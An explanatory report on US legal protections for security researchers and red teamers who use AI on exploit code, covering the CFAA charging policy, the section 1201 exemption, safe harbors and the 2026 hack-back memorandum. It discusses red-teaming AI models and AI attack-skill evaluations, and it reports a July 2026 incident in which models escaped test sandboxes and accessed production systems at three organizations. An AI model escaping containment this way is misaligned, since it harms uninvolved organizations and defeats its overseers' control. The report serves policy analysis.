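# Legal protection for defenders and red teamers who use AI on exploit code and attack data

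## Who uses AI on exploit code, and what legal risks they run

People who protect computer systems spend much of their time studying attacks. They take apart malicious programs, read the logs that intruders leave behind, and collect phishing kits and other attack artifacts. Many also write exploit code, which uses a flaw in software to make it do what its owner did not permit. They do this because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Red teamers imitate attackers to find a system's weaknesses before real attackers do. Because these techniques are the same ones attackers use, a prosecutor or an angry software company may mistake the work for a real attack.

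Two federal laws cause most of the worry in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main hacking statute, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization from its owner. Section 1201 of the copyright code forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, a category that includes most software. Researchers have won three partial protections: a Justice Department policy against charging people for good-faith security research, an exemption from section 1201, and promises by individual companies not to sue. All three began before AI models could write and run exploits. Defenders now use such models routinely, and it is not obvious which of the protections cover that use.

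### How much discovery now uses AI

Most publicly reported software flaws receive a CVE record, an entry in a shared international catalogue. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a research group's running tally, shows 17,223 new records for November 2026, compared with a monthly average of just under 4,000 in 2025. The tally covers every published flaw, whoever or whatever found it. In a note on an earlier jump, in June, Epoch AI cautioned that part of that rise may come from greater interest in hunting for bugs.

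AI companies publish narrower figures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps a dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software. As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not plan to fix. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

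Neither count proves that AI caused the surge. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides better evidence. It studies Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected large firms early access to a model unusually good at finding flaws. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced only 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. The two results are compatible, because a company that finds a flaw in its own product with Claude has little reason to credit Anthropic in the record, and many findings are still unpublished. The exact share is uncertain, but defenders clearly now do a good deal of their ordinary work with tools that can also be used for attacks.

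### Three example jobs

Three jobs cover most of the situations in which the law matters.

**Job A: explaining malware.** An analyst finds a suspicious file on an employer's network and gives it to a hosted AI model, which runs on the provider's computers, to learn what the file does, which servers it contacts and how to detect other copies. The analyst doesn't break into any system, but does hold a malicious program and send it to another company, perhaps along with data that the attacker stole from someone else.

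**Job B: attacking a client's system.** A company hires a tester to attack its network under a contract that lists the machines the tester may touch. The tester gives the work to an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps on its own. The agent looks for a flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. This job involves entering another party's computer, so the legal risk depends on whether the contract covers that computer. A client can give permission only for what it controls, and companies often run their systems on machines owned by a cloud supplier.

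**Job C is measuring a model's attack skill.** An evaluator has a model attack systems in a closed test environment to learn how dangerous it would be if misused. Mosk describes two such tests by government bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses ExploitBench, in which a model tries to develop working exploits in controlled environments and is scored on the share of attack goals it reaches. Britain's AI Security Institute built a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with no active defenders. Claude Mythos Preview, the Glasswing model, completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts.

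In job C the evaluator controls every machine under attack, so the hacking statutes should not apply as long as the environment stays closed. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, Anthropic acknowledged that in July 2026 its models escaped test sandboxes and gained unauthorized access to production systems at three organizations. When a model escapes, the evaluation raises the same legal question as a test that goes beyond its contract.

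### Testing with AI and testing AI

"AI red teaming" has two meanings that people often mix up. It can mean using an AI model to attack something else, such as a web server, or attacking the AI model itself, for instance by looking for prompts that make a chatbot give dangerous instructions or leak private data. The two take some of the same skills but raise mostly different legal questions.

When the model is the tool, as in job B, the main legal questions are who owns the target computer and whether the owner agreed to the test. Whether the tester wrote the exploit by hand or had an agent write it makes little difference to authorization. In job A there is no target computer, and the law on malware and stolen data matters more.

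When researchers test the model itself, the provider both owns the system and sets the rules for using it. A researcher with an ordinary account already has permission to send prompts, so the dispute is over which prompts are allowed. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy, has said that leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, so researchers risk a ban or even legal action. In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, which it defined around testing and correcting a security flaw or vulnerability. A chatbot that produces a racist answer or a recipe for a poison may have no security flaw in that sense, so it is unclear whether the policy covers testing for such answers. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders for reporting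 flaws), told CyberScoop that the company had pressed the department for guidance on how the policy applies to AI systems.

HackerOne offers two safe harbor templates. The Gold Standard Safe Harbor, from 2022, covers research on ordinary software. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) added a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for people who test AI systems. Someone who tests a company's payroll server with an AI agent needs the 2022 document, because the newer one, despite its name, doesn't obviously cover that work.

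Job C is mostly AI testing, since the evaluator measures the model's ability. But the test involves writing exploits, so an evaluator can trigger the same safeguards as the tester in job B. Some work both uses AI and tests it, as when a client asks for an AI-driven attack on its own customer-service chatbot.

### Four risks, and who controls them

Criminal prosecution is the most frightening risk, but probably the least likely one for careful defenders. Federal prosecutors decide whether to bring a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and state prosecutors decide separately under state hacking laws. Because a conviction can mean prison, even a remote chance of prosecution affects what people are willing to study.

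Private parties decide whether to bring civil suits. The same federal act lets people who suffer certain kinds of damage or loss sue the person responsible, and a copyright owner can sue over circumvention. According to a lawyers' analysis on Mondaq, the Justice Department's 2022 policy does not affect civil claims. In job B, the client has agreed to the test, so the likely claimant is an outsider whose machine the agent touched by mistake.

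Breaching a model provider's terms is separate from breaking the law, and the provider decides the consequence, which is usually loss of the account. A tester who has a client's full written permission can still be in breach. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, gives verified users fewer refusals on security tasks, but approval covers internal work by default, and serving customers without further approval is grounds for removal. An AI company's approval also doesn't give anyone the right to enter a third party's computer. Anthropic requires in-house red teams that apply for offensive work to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

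A model's refusal carries no legal penalty, but it may stop more work than the other risks combined. The provider controls refusals through the model's training and through classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work" because the same skill can fix a flaw or exploit it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that, in a test of 50 attack tasks, those safeguards stopped every one at the first prompt for a user without vetted access. Defenders cannot appeal a refusal in court. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected to this concentration of power. They accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but argued that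 a private company should not decide alone whose infrastructure gets defended first.

Both of the provider's powers are weaker when a defender uses their own hardware to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The license may still set conditions and the model may still refuse some requests, but the provider has no hosted account to close. This is a realistic option. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to five months earlier, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). The choice of model does not affect the risk of prosecution or a civil suit.

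### Four kinds of protection

Lawyers and researchers use "safe harbor" for almost any assurance that good-faith work will go unpunished, but these assurances vary widely in who has to honor them.

| Kind of protection | Example | Whom it binds | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging policy: a prosecutor's published rule on which cases to bring | The Justice Department's 2022 policy on hacking charges | Federal prosecutors, as internal guidance | The Justice Department, without a vote in Congress |
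| Regulatory exemption: a rule that lifts a legal ban for certain uses | The section 1201 exemption for security research | Courts, and so prosecutors and copyright owners, but only on claims of circumvention | The Librarian of Congress, who must renew it every three years or it lapses |
| Contractual safe harbor: an organization's promise not to act against people who meet its conditions | The terms of a company's bug bounty program | The organization that makes the promise | That organization, at least for future work |
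| Statutory defense: a defense written into legislation | None for researchers in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Courts, which must apply it to the claims it covers | The legislature |

The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the part of its manual that contains its policy on charging hacking cases, guides the government's attorneys but does not change the law. If a federal prosecutor charges a researcher despite the policy, the researcher cannot ask a judge to enforce it. The policy is still useful because a researcher who is never charged does not have to pay for a defense, even a successful one.

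Under HackerOne's standard contractual safe harbor, an organization promises not to take legal action and states that good-faith research on its systems is authorized. Because hacking law depends on whether access was authorized, that statement may weaken a criminal charge as well as a civil claim. The promise itself binds only the organization that makes it. GitHub, which hosts software code, promises not to pursue researchers for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, but it cannot waive another company's rights. So when a report also affects another company, GitHub shares the technical substance only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher.

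Governments have encouraged such promises without giving them legal force. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands advised software makers to adopt safe harbor language, but *Policy Pulse* noted that the advice did not change any statute under which researchers could be prosecuted. Only a legislature can create a statutory defense. Of these protections, it is the hardest to obtain or take away, but a defendant may still have to prove in court that its conditions apply.

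None of the four requires an AI company to answer a prompt. Vetted access can reduce refusals, but it is a commercial arrangement. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The hired tester in job B may therefore need several permissions. The client's contract authorizes testing on the client's machines, but if the agent reaches a cloud supplier's server, that contract does not bind the supplier. The Justice Department's policy might persuade a federal prosecutor not to bring charges, depending on the facts, but the supplier could still sue. And if the tester never obtained the AI provider's approval for client work, the provider can close the account during the job, even if the agent touched only the client's machines.

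## The Justice Department's policy on charging security researchers

The Justice Department's May 2022 policy on good-faith security research, the first of its kind, limits how federal prosecutors use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a very broad statute. Congress passed the act in 1986, when most computers were not networked, and has widened it several times since. It applies to any "protected computer", which includes every computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and in practice almost anything connected to the internet.

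### What the act forbids

Researchers worry most about section 1030(a)(2). A person violates it by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. The information need not be secret, and reading it counts as obtaining it. A first offense is usually a misdemeanor. It becomes a felony, with up to five years in prison, if the person acted for financial gain, meant to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Testers and bounty hunters work for money, so a prosecutor could charge one who went beyond the permission given with a felony.

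Congress never defined "authorization", but it defined exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter. For years, courts disagreed about whether a written rule, such as an employer's policy or a website's terms, could take away that entitlement.

Other parts of the act deal with damage, which means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. An exploit that crashes a server damages it, even if the server restarts a minute later. Anyone who knowingly sends code to a computer and intentionally damages it without authorization commits a crime, even if they never log in. Lesser offenses cover people who break in and recklessly cause damage, or who break in and cause damage and loss without meaning to.

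The act also gives victims two years to sue. A private plaintiff usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within one year, although physical injury, a threat to public health and a few other harms also qualify. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, so a company that hires outside investigators can reach the threshold without losing any data.

Even the malware analyst in job A could violate the act by using a password found in the malware to log in to the attacker's server, because the act has no exception for computers that belong to criminals.

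### How prosecutors and courts fought over its breadth

Two prosecutions shaped how researchers saw the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a partner discovered that an AT&T website would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the right device number. They wrote a script that guessed the numbers, collected about 114,000 addresses and gave them to the news site Gawker. A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In 2014 an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court did not decide whether it was unauthorized access to collect data that a public website sent to anyone who entered the right number.

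The other defendant was Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who downloaded millions of academic articles from the JSTOR archive through the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors eventually brought 13 felony counts, most of them under the CFAA. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before trial. Although he had not been testing anyone's security, many researchers concluded from his case that a dispute over access rules could lead to years in prison.

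The Department of Justice's next step was *Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters* (2014), a memorandum to its own lawyers. It listed eight factors for deciding whether a case deserved federal charges, including the sensitivity of the system, the harm to victims and the need for deterrence. It did not mention security research. It stated that prosecution "may not be warranted" if a defendant had only broken a website's terms of service. It also noted that courts in several regions would let prosecutors charge an employee for breaking a company's access policy.

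Researchers could not take even that limited reassurance from the memorandum at first, because it was internal. The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016) reported that the department released it in October 2016 during a lawsuit over the act. The Intercept's publisher was one of the plaintiffs. In the department's blog post about the release, *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters*, officials still called for updates to the act to help them bring cases.

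That lawsuit became *Sandvig v. Barr*. Academics wanted to create fake profiles on job sites, against the sites' terms, to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. They asked a federal court in Washington to rule that the Constitution protected the work. In March 2020 Judge John Bates decided that breaking a website's terms was not a crime under the act, and dismissed the case because the academics no longer faced the threat of prosecution they had sued over. The decision did not bind other courts.

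The Supreme Court took up a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database that he was allowed to use only for police work. In June 2021 the court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded authorized access. The majority described a "gates-up-or-down" test, which depends on whether a person can enter a computer and the particular area within it, such as a file or folder. A person who can enter does not violate the act by doing so for a bad reason.

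In a footnote in *Van Buren*, the court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put data off limits under the law, or whether a contract can too. If a client's contract bars a hired tester from a payroll database but the tester's credentials open it anyway, the ruling does not settle whether entering it is a crime.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, applied the test to public websites in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The data company hiQ used automated software to copy public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn sent it a letter demanding that it stop. In April 2022 the court found that the act probably did not apply, because a page open to everyone has no access restriction. This ruling was preliminary. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended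 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. The case gives researchers who scan the public web some reassurance about hacking charges, but not about contract claims.

### How the department came to write the 2022 policy

By the time of *hiQ*, department lawyers had been talking with researchers for years. Leonard Bailey, who ran the cybersecurity unit of the department's Criminal Division, described those talks in August 2026 at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference. The disclosure project disclose.io summarized his account in *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers*. Bailey began with the Swartz prosecution, then turned to a friendly early meeting between researchers and prosecutors that changed nothing. The two sides made progress through months of weekly phone calls about where legitimate research ends and crime begins.

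The Daily Herald's *Here's how the Justice Department wants to befriend ethical hackers* reports that Bailey had also invited hackers to air their grievances and offer policy advice in an earlier BSides talk. According to the program notes for that talk, in InfoconDB's *Let's hear from the Hackers*, his colleagues had already helped the Pentagon invite hackers to test its systems, published a framework for vulnerability disclosure policies and argued for a wider copyright exemption for researchers. So the 2022 policy grew out of an existing relationship. It also came eleven months after *Van Buren*, which had made some of the department's broader theories untenable. Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* describes the new text as bringing the department's manual closer to that ruling.

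Bailey is an official describing his own achievement, and he probably gives the phone calls more credit than a defense lawyer would. But *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that he also concluded the act is unlikely to change any time soon because Congress is broken.

### The policy, clause by clause

Under the Department of Justice manual, prosecutors will charge unauthorized access only if nobody with the power to permit the access had done so, the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized, and the case would serve the department's goals. The knowledge condition helps a tester whose AI agent accesses a cloud supplier's server without the tester noticing, but not one who sees the supplier's address in the logs and lets the agent continue. Being unaware of the law does not help either, because the condition concerns facts.

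The policy's test for exceeding authorized access is stricter than *Van Buren* required. Code or configuration must divide the computer into areas, such as separate accounts or folders, and the defendant must have knowingly entered an area that was entirely off limits. A contract can put an existing area off limits if the ban applies in all circumstances, but it cannot create the division itself. The policy therefore does not protect the tester who opens the forbidden payroll database, because the database is a separate area and the contract bans all access to it.

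An ordinary breach of terms of service is not enough for the department to bring charges. It listed examples it would not charge, such as embellishing a dating profile, using a pseudonym on a site that bans them, or checking sports scores at work. It also dropped the argument that a user automatically loses authorization by breaking a contract. These limits protect people who test AI models more clearly than the research clause does. On the department's reading, someone with an ordinary chatbot account who sends prompts the provider forbids has only broken a contract.

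That protection weakens once the provider objects. If an owner expressly revokes permission, for example in a clear written demand that the user receives and understands, the department will treat later access as unauthorized. A researcher who loses an account, receives such a demand and then opens a new account under another name is in a much worse position than one who only broke the terms. The department made no exception to this rule for public websites, although the Ninth Circuit had concluded a month earlier that LinkedIn probably could not use such a letter to close off pages that anyone could read.

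The policy lists eight factors for deciding whether a case serves the department's goals, and the last concerns security research. Prosecutors weigh the other seven against each other, but under the eighth they "should decline prosecution" if the available evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to be. The department took its definition of such research from the Register of Copyrights, who had recommended it in October 2021 for the copyright exemption.

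Under that definition, the person must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. This fits job B fairly well, even where the tester goes beyond the contract by mistake. It fits job C badly, because the evaluator wants to know how well a model attacks and studies the target's flaws only to find that out. If the model escapes and breaks into a real company's server, the evaluator would have trouble claiming that the access was solely to test that company's security, and would do better to argue that they didn't know about it. The login to an attacker's server fits worse still, because the analyst wants information about a criminal and isn't trying to fix the criminal's software.

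The researcher must also work in a way "designed to avoid any harm" to other people. The word "designed" refers to how the researcher planned the work, so an accident does not automatically take a researcher outside the policy. For a tester who uses an AI agent, good evidence of such planning would include a fixed list of addresses the agent may contact, a human check before the agent runs an exploit, and complete logs. The policy mentions none of these, but a prosecutor needs some basis for judging intent, and such records would help testers show that they planned to avoid harm.

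Finally, the researcher must use what they learn "primarily" to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. "Primarily" leaves room for a conference talk or a bounty payment alongside a report to the owner. Someone who sells a working exploit to the highest bidder would struggle to qualify. The department's example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owner, even if the person calls it research.

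Before bringing any charge under the act, a prosecutor must consult the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section, the department's specialists in such cases. The 2014 memorandum already required this. Under the 2022 policy, a prosecutor who wants to go ahead against the specialists' written recommendation must also first tell the office of the deputy attorney general, the department's second-ranking official, and needs that office's approval for a charge of exceeding authorized access. Under another part of the department's manual, senior officials consider an office's compliance with this policy when they sort out overlapping investigations. These internal checks may protect researchers more than the policy's definition of good-faith security research does, because they involve specialists who can tell a vulnerability scan from a criminal intrusion.

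One factor carried over from 2014 could work against people who use AI. Prosecutors may treat "use of a novel or sophisticated technique" as a reason to seek deterrence, and using an autonomous agent that writes its own exploits could easily count. The research instruction should override this factor for anyone who meets the definition of good-faith security research, but prosecutors could be more inclined to charge someone who narrowly misses the definition if they used such an agent.

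The policy has no separate rule for AI agents. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit took the view in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that the user who directs an agent is the one accessing a website. Bailey made a similar argument from a prosecutor's perspective in Las Vegas, saying that people can be accountable when they know how a model behaves and keep using it that way.

### What the policy does not protect against

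The policy is still in force. As of May 2026, it remained in the Justice Manual, unchanged since May 2022. The department has moved the press release announcing it to a web archive, with a warning that the contents may be outdated. That warning could mislead someone who finds the release first, but archiving the release did not repeal the policy.

An attorney general could withdraw the policy at any time. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, so a new administration could then charge people for research they did while the policy was in force. A defendant might argue that this was unfair, but the policy includes a disclaimer of any enforceable "right or benefit" to defeat that argument.

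State prosecutors never had to follow the Justice Department's policy. In October 2021, the governor of Missouri called for prosecuting a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state website and had warned the state before publishing. Four months later, the county prosecutor declined to bring charges. In Iowa in 2019, a sheriff jailed two testers from the security firm Coalfire for entering a county courthouse at night, although the state's court administration had hired them to do it. The county argued that the state had no power to authorize a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges after several months. The charges were for burglary, not hacking, but as in job B, the client had signed a contract for something it may not have controlled.

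The policy doesn't affect civil suits, but *Van Buren* gives researchers some help there. In that case, the Supreme Court remarked that the act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files, and defendants have since used the remark to contest claims based on embarrassment or lost business. A company still has a much stronger claim if it sues over the cost of investigating the intrusion.

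The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has defended many researchers, called the policy a good start that did not go far enough. It pointed out that the policy does not bind courts or future administrations. It also objected to the word "solely" in the definition, which could exclude a researcher who wants to improve security but also hopes for payment or recognition. Almost every professional has such mixed motives, so a literal reading would exclude most of the people the definition was written for. No prosecutor has publicly argued for that reading.

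When she announced the policy, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the Department of Justice had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* likewise described the change as putting a longstanding informal position in writing.

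The record is broadly consistent with Monaco's claim, but it doesn't resolve the EFF's objection. Auernheimer, the nearest thing to a counterexample, gave the addresses to a journalist without first reporting the flaw to AT&T, and prosecutors produced chat logs in which he and his partner discussed profiting from it. He probably wouldn't meet the 2022 definition, and it wouldn't protect Swartz either. But if the department never wanted to charge careful researchers, it gave up very little by promising not to, and it would have given up equally little by supporting a defense in the statute. The policy's practical benefit is that a company's lawyer can't threaten a careful researcher with federal prosecution as convincingly as before.

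### The August 2026 program for attacking foreign criminals

The government has since authorized some private hacking in much firmer terms. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted American companies break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) defines one kind of permitted operation as covertly accessing systems "without authorization from the owner or operator", which is close to how the CFAA words the crime.

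A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. One director from each department must review every operation and approve it in writing beforehand. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to an armed attack under international law. Targets must be foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans and are not part of a foreign government or wholly run by one. A company that strays onto an American's computer must stop at once and report it. The departments may also demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. The text leaves the bond to the departments' discretion, although some summaries describe it as compulsory.

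Lawyers disagree about how much protection a company gets in return. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) says the memorandum "purports to provide federal criminal immunity", but the public text never mentions immunity. The more likely legal basis is section 1030(f) of the CFAA, which exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage* (2026) notes that the memorandum describes the operations as part of federal law enforcement's own work, apparently to bring the companies within that exemption. Cooper and Chertoff were more doubtful. Their *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026) argues that no general doctrine protects contractors from federal criminal liability,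 so the government would have to promise immunity in the contract or a side letter.

The disagreement may not matter much for approved operations, since the department that would have to prosecute has already approved the work, but it matters a great deal once a company exceeds that approval. Cooper and Chertoff warned that an AI agent that exceeds its limits would by definition be acting outside government supervision, and that the company could be liable for what it did.

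Protection from civil suits is weaker. Criminals often route attacks through innocent people's hijacked computers, and the owner of one could sue a company that disrupts it. Crowell & Moring saw no safe harbor against such claims. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) left the question more open, since the 1030(f) exemption might also defeat a civil claim under the CFAA. That seems right, because a plaintiff has to prove a violation and exempt activity doesn't violate the act. But the company might have to litigate for years to establish that the exemption covers private firms, and the exemption would not defeat claims under state law. Paul, Weiss pointed to a doctrine that shields some contractors who carry out government orders. Cooper and Chertoff replied, in effect, that a recent Supreme Court decision involving the contractor Fluor limits such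 protection to conduct the government ordered or authorized. An American contract also can't stop a foreign country from applying its own hacking laws.

None of the three example jobs qualifies for the program. A malware analyst cannot use it to justify accessing an attacker's server on their own, and a tester cannot use it to excuse a mistake on a client's network. Companies may continue any defensive work that was already lawful, but the memorandum does not make any more of it lawful. *Policy Pulse* complained in its August 16 issue that companies that attack criminals now have a formal route to authorization, while people who look for flaws in order to fix them still depend on prosecutors' discretion. The complaint is fair, but the companies give up control over what they do, and a researcher who needed written approval from two departments before every test could do little testing.

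The two arrangements have the same legal weakness. A later administration can cancel either one because both are acts of the executive branch, and the memorandum ends with nearly the same disclaimer of enforceable rights as the charging policy.

The program also seems slow to start. The directors cannot approve any operation without operating procedures, which they had until October 11 to write. On October 15, Nextgov/FCW's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported that the government was moving to fill the program's leadership posts. The departments do not appear to have published the procedures, and parts may stay secret because the procedures must conform to a classified annex. Researchers still have a reason to look for them, since *Policy Pulse* expects any definition of "authorized" access the two departments adopt to be used in later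 court arguments about what the word means in the CFAA.

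## The copyright exemption for security research and the refused AI exemption

The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from a copyright exemption that deals with a different obstacle, the digital locks manufacturers put on the software in cars, phones and medical devices. Manufacturers often use these locks for reasons that have little to do with piracy. A researcher looking for flaws in the software may have to break the lock first.

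### The two bans in section 1201

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to protect films, music and software from mass copying. It bans circumvention, which means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise getting around a technological measure, without the copyright owner's authority. The measure must "effectively control access to a work", meaning that a person must ordinarily apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access. A password meets this test. Encryption does too, even if it is weak, because courts have read "effectively" as describing a measure's function rather than its strength.

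Courts disagree about whether circumvention is unlawful when it has nothing to do with infringement. In a 2004 case about garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable connection between the two. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in 2010. Security researchers rarely infringe, because copying a program to study it is usually fair use. But in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, that may not protect them from a section 1201 claim.

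A copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention without proving any loss. Willful circumvention for commercial advantage or private financial gain is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offense.

A separate ban forbids anyone to make, sell or provide a product or service that is primarily designed for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention. The Librarian of Congress grants the three-year exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes in a footnote that the Librarian cannot exempt anyone from the ban on tools. The law can therefore permit a researcher to circumvent an access control but forbid anyone to sell the researcher a tool for doing so.

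The tool ban also worries people who publish their methods. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sued the government in 2016, partly because he planned a book on security research that would explain how to get around such locks. The government later conceded that the book would not violate the statute. That concession gives some reassurance to people who write explanations, but less to people who release working code. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected the lawsuit's broader claim that section 1201 violates the First Amendment.

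### Why the permanent exception for security testing was too narrow

Congress foresaw part of the problem, and section 1201(j) permanently allows people to test a computer for security flaws in good faith if its owner or operator agrees. It also lets them develop and distribute tools made solely for such testing, which no three-year exemption can allow.

The copyright exception's conditions suit a consultant better than an academic. To decide whether someone qualifies, a court must consider whether they used the results solely to promote the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared them directly with its developer. A consultant who tests a client's network and reports to the client fits easily. A professor who buys an insulin pump, finds a flaw and publishes a warning for every patient with that model does not fit easily, because most of the benefit goes to people other than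 the pump's owner. The testing must also not break any other law, including the CFAA, so a researcher found to have broken a hacking law loses the copyright exception too.

In 2005, this uncertainty delayed two Princeton researchers, Edward Felten and J. Alex Halderman, who had found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs opened security holes in customers' computers. They held back their findings for several weeks while they consulted lawyers, and another researcher published first. The Register could not say with confidence that section 1201(j) covered their work, because that section refers to access to a computer and they were bypassing a lock on a sound recording. The Librarian granted an exemption for such CDs in 2006 and another for video games in 2010, but neither covered research on cars or pacemakers.

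In a 2017 study, the Copyright Office recommended that Congress broaden section 1201(j). Congress has not done so, and researchers have had to rely on the temporary exemption.

### How the security research exemption widened from 2015 to 2024

The first general exemption for security research came in 2015. Later rules removed several of its conditions.

| Rule | Devices | Right to use the device | Test environment | Other laws |
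|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and implantable medical devices not used for patients | The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully | "Controlled" and designed to avoid harm | Breaking any other law forfeits the exemption |
| 2018 | Any | Lawful acquisition, or permission from the computer's owner or operator | Designed to avoid harm | Unchanged |
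| 2021 | Any | Unchanged | Unchanged | Breaking another law no longer forfeits the exemption, but the researcher is still liable under that law |
| 2024 | Any | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Felten, Halderman, Green and other academics had asked for an exemption covering all software. Carmakers, medical device companies and the software trade group BSA opposed them, and federal agencies responsible for road safety, pollution and medical devices also raised concerns. The Librarian compromised by listing the permitted devices and delaying the exemption by a year for all of them except voting machines, so that the agencies could prepare. This was an odd use of copyright law, because the agencies were worried about crashes and emissions, which section 1201 does not regulate.

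Felten and Halderman returned in 2018 with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. They objected that the device list excluded much of the equipment that mattered, such as industrial controls, and that it was unclear how "controlled" a test environment had to be. Voting machine makers and copyright owners opposed expanding the exemption, but the Justice Department's computer crime section, which later helped write the 2022 charging policy, supported much of the expansion. The Librarian dropped the device list and the word "controlled". The 2018 rule also extended the exemption to researchers who do not own the machine but have permission from its owner or operator, such as the hired tester in job B who has to break a lock on a client's equipment.

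Until 2021, the Librarian exempted research only if it broke no other law. A researcher who violated an unrelated statute, even a minor one, could therefore also face a copyright claim for research that was otherwise exempt. Halderman, the Center for Democracy & Technology and a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (a professional society) asked the Register to drop the condition. Trade groups for copyright owners opposed further changes to the exemption. The Register recommended replacing the condition with a warning that the exemption is not a defense under other laws. She kept the limiting words "solely" and "primarily", which the Justice Department later copied.

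The 2024 rule renewed the exemption without changing it. By then the main argument was about whether researchers needed another exemption for testing AI systems.

### The 2024 request for an AI exemption

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research their biases. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendations for that year's rule, Weiss proposed no regulatory wording and did not take part in the hearings. HackerOne, the consultancy OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection for researchers, took over the work and wanted the exemption to cover all kinds of harmful output. They first called this "alignment" research. At the suggestion of a group of academics led by Kevin Klyman, they settled on "trustworthiness",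 a broader term for whether a system behaves as people can reasonably expect, without discrimination, infringement or other harmful output.

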